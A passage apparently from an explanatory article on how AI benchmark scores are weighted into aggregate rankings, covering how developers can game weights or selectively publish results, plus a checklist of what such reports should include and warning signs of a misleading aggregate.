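Fixing the weights early may only move the dispute over them to an earlier stage. A developer on the committee can argue for weights that favor its own model, and a developer outside it can train for whatever weights the committee announces. Developers can also choose which benchmarks to take part in and which scores to publish, and leaving out a bad result gives it a weight of zero. Haupt and colleagues note that labs can "select for flattering weights" in this way, and their model, which has only one benchmark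 designer, does not solve the problem.

Some of these problems can be prevented if people with no stake in the result set the weights and evaluators run every test on every system. An evaluator who fears that developers will train for the weights can give a sealed copy to a third party and reveal it after testing, though sealed weights can't steer research as Haupt and colleagues intend. The most useful protection is to publish each system's error under each condition, so that readers who distrust the weights can apply their own.

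### What to report, and when to be suspicious

A report that ranks systems by an aggregate score should include:

- every system's error and number of test cases in every condition, with missing results marked
- the weights, the penalty, who chose them, when, and why
- the break-even share for the leading systems, and the best and worst margin over a stated range of weights
- how often the leader stays ahead when the weights vary, and separately when the test cases do
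- the ranking under at least one other penalty
- case-by-case results, where privacy and security allow, so that others can resample them

Readers should be wary of a published aggregate if:

- the report gives only the overall score
- the systems took different tests, or the average skips a system's missing results
- the weights changed after the results came in, or have no stated reason
- the leader's margin is smaller than its sampling error
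- first place depends on one small condition or one doubtful measure
- the report lists a few alternative weightings without saying how many the evaluator tried
- the only evidence of stability is a high correlation between rankings, which can hide large moves such as the jump from sixth to second in *Dual Exam*
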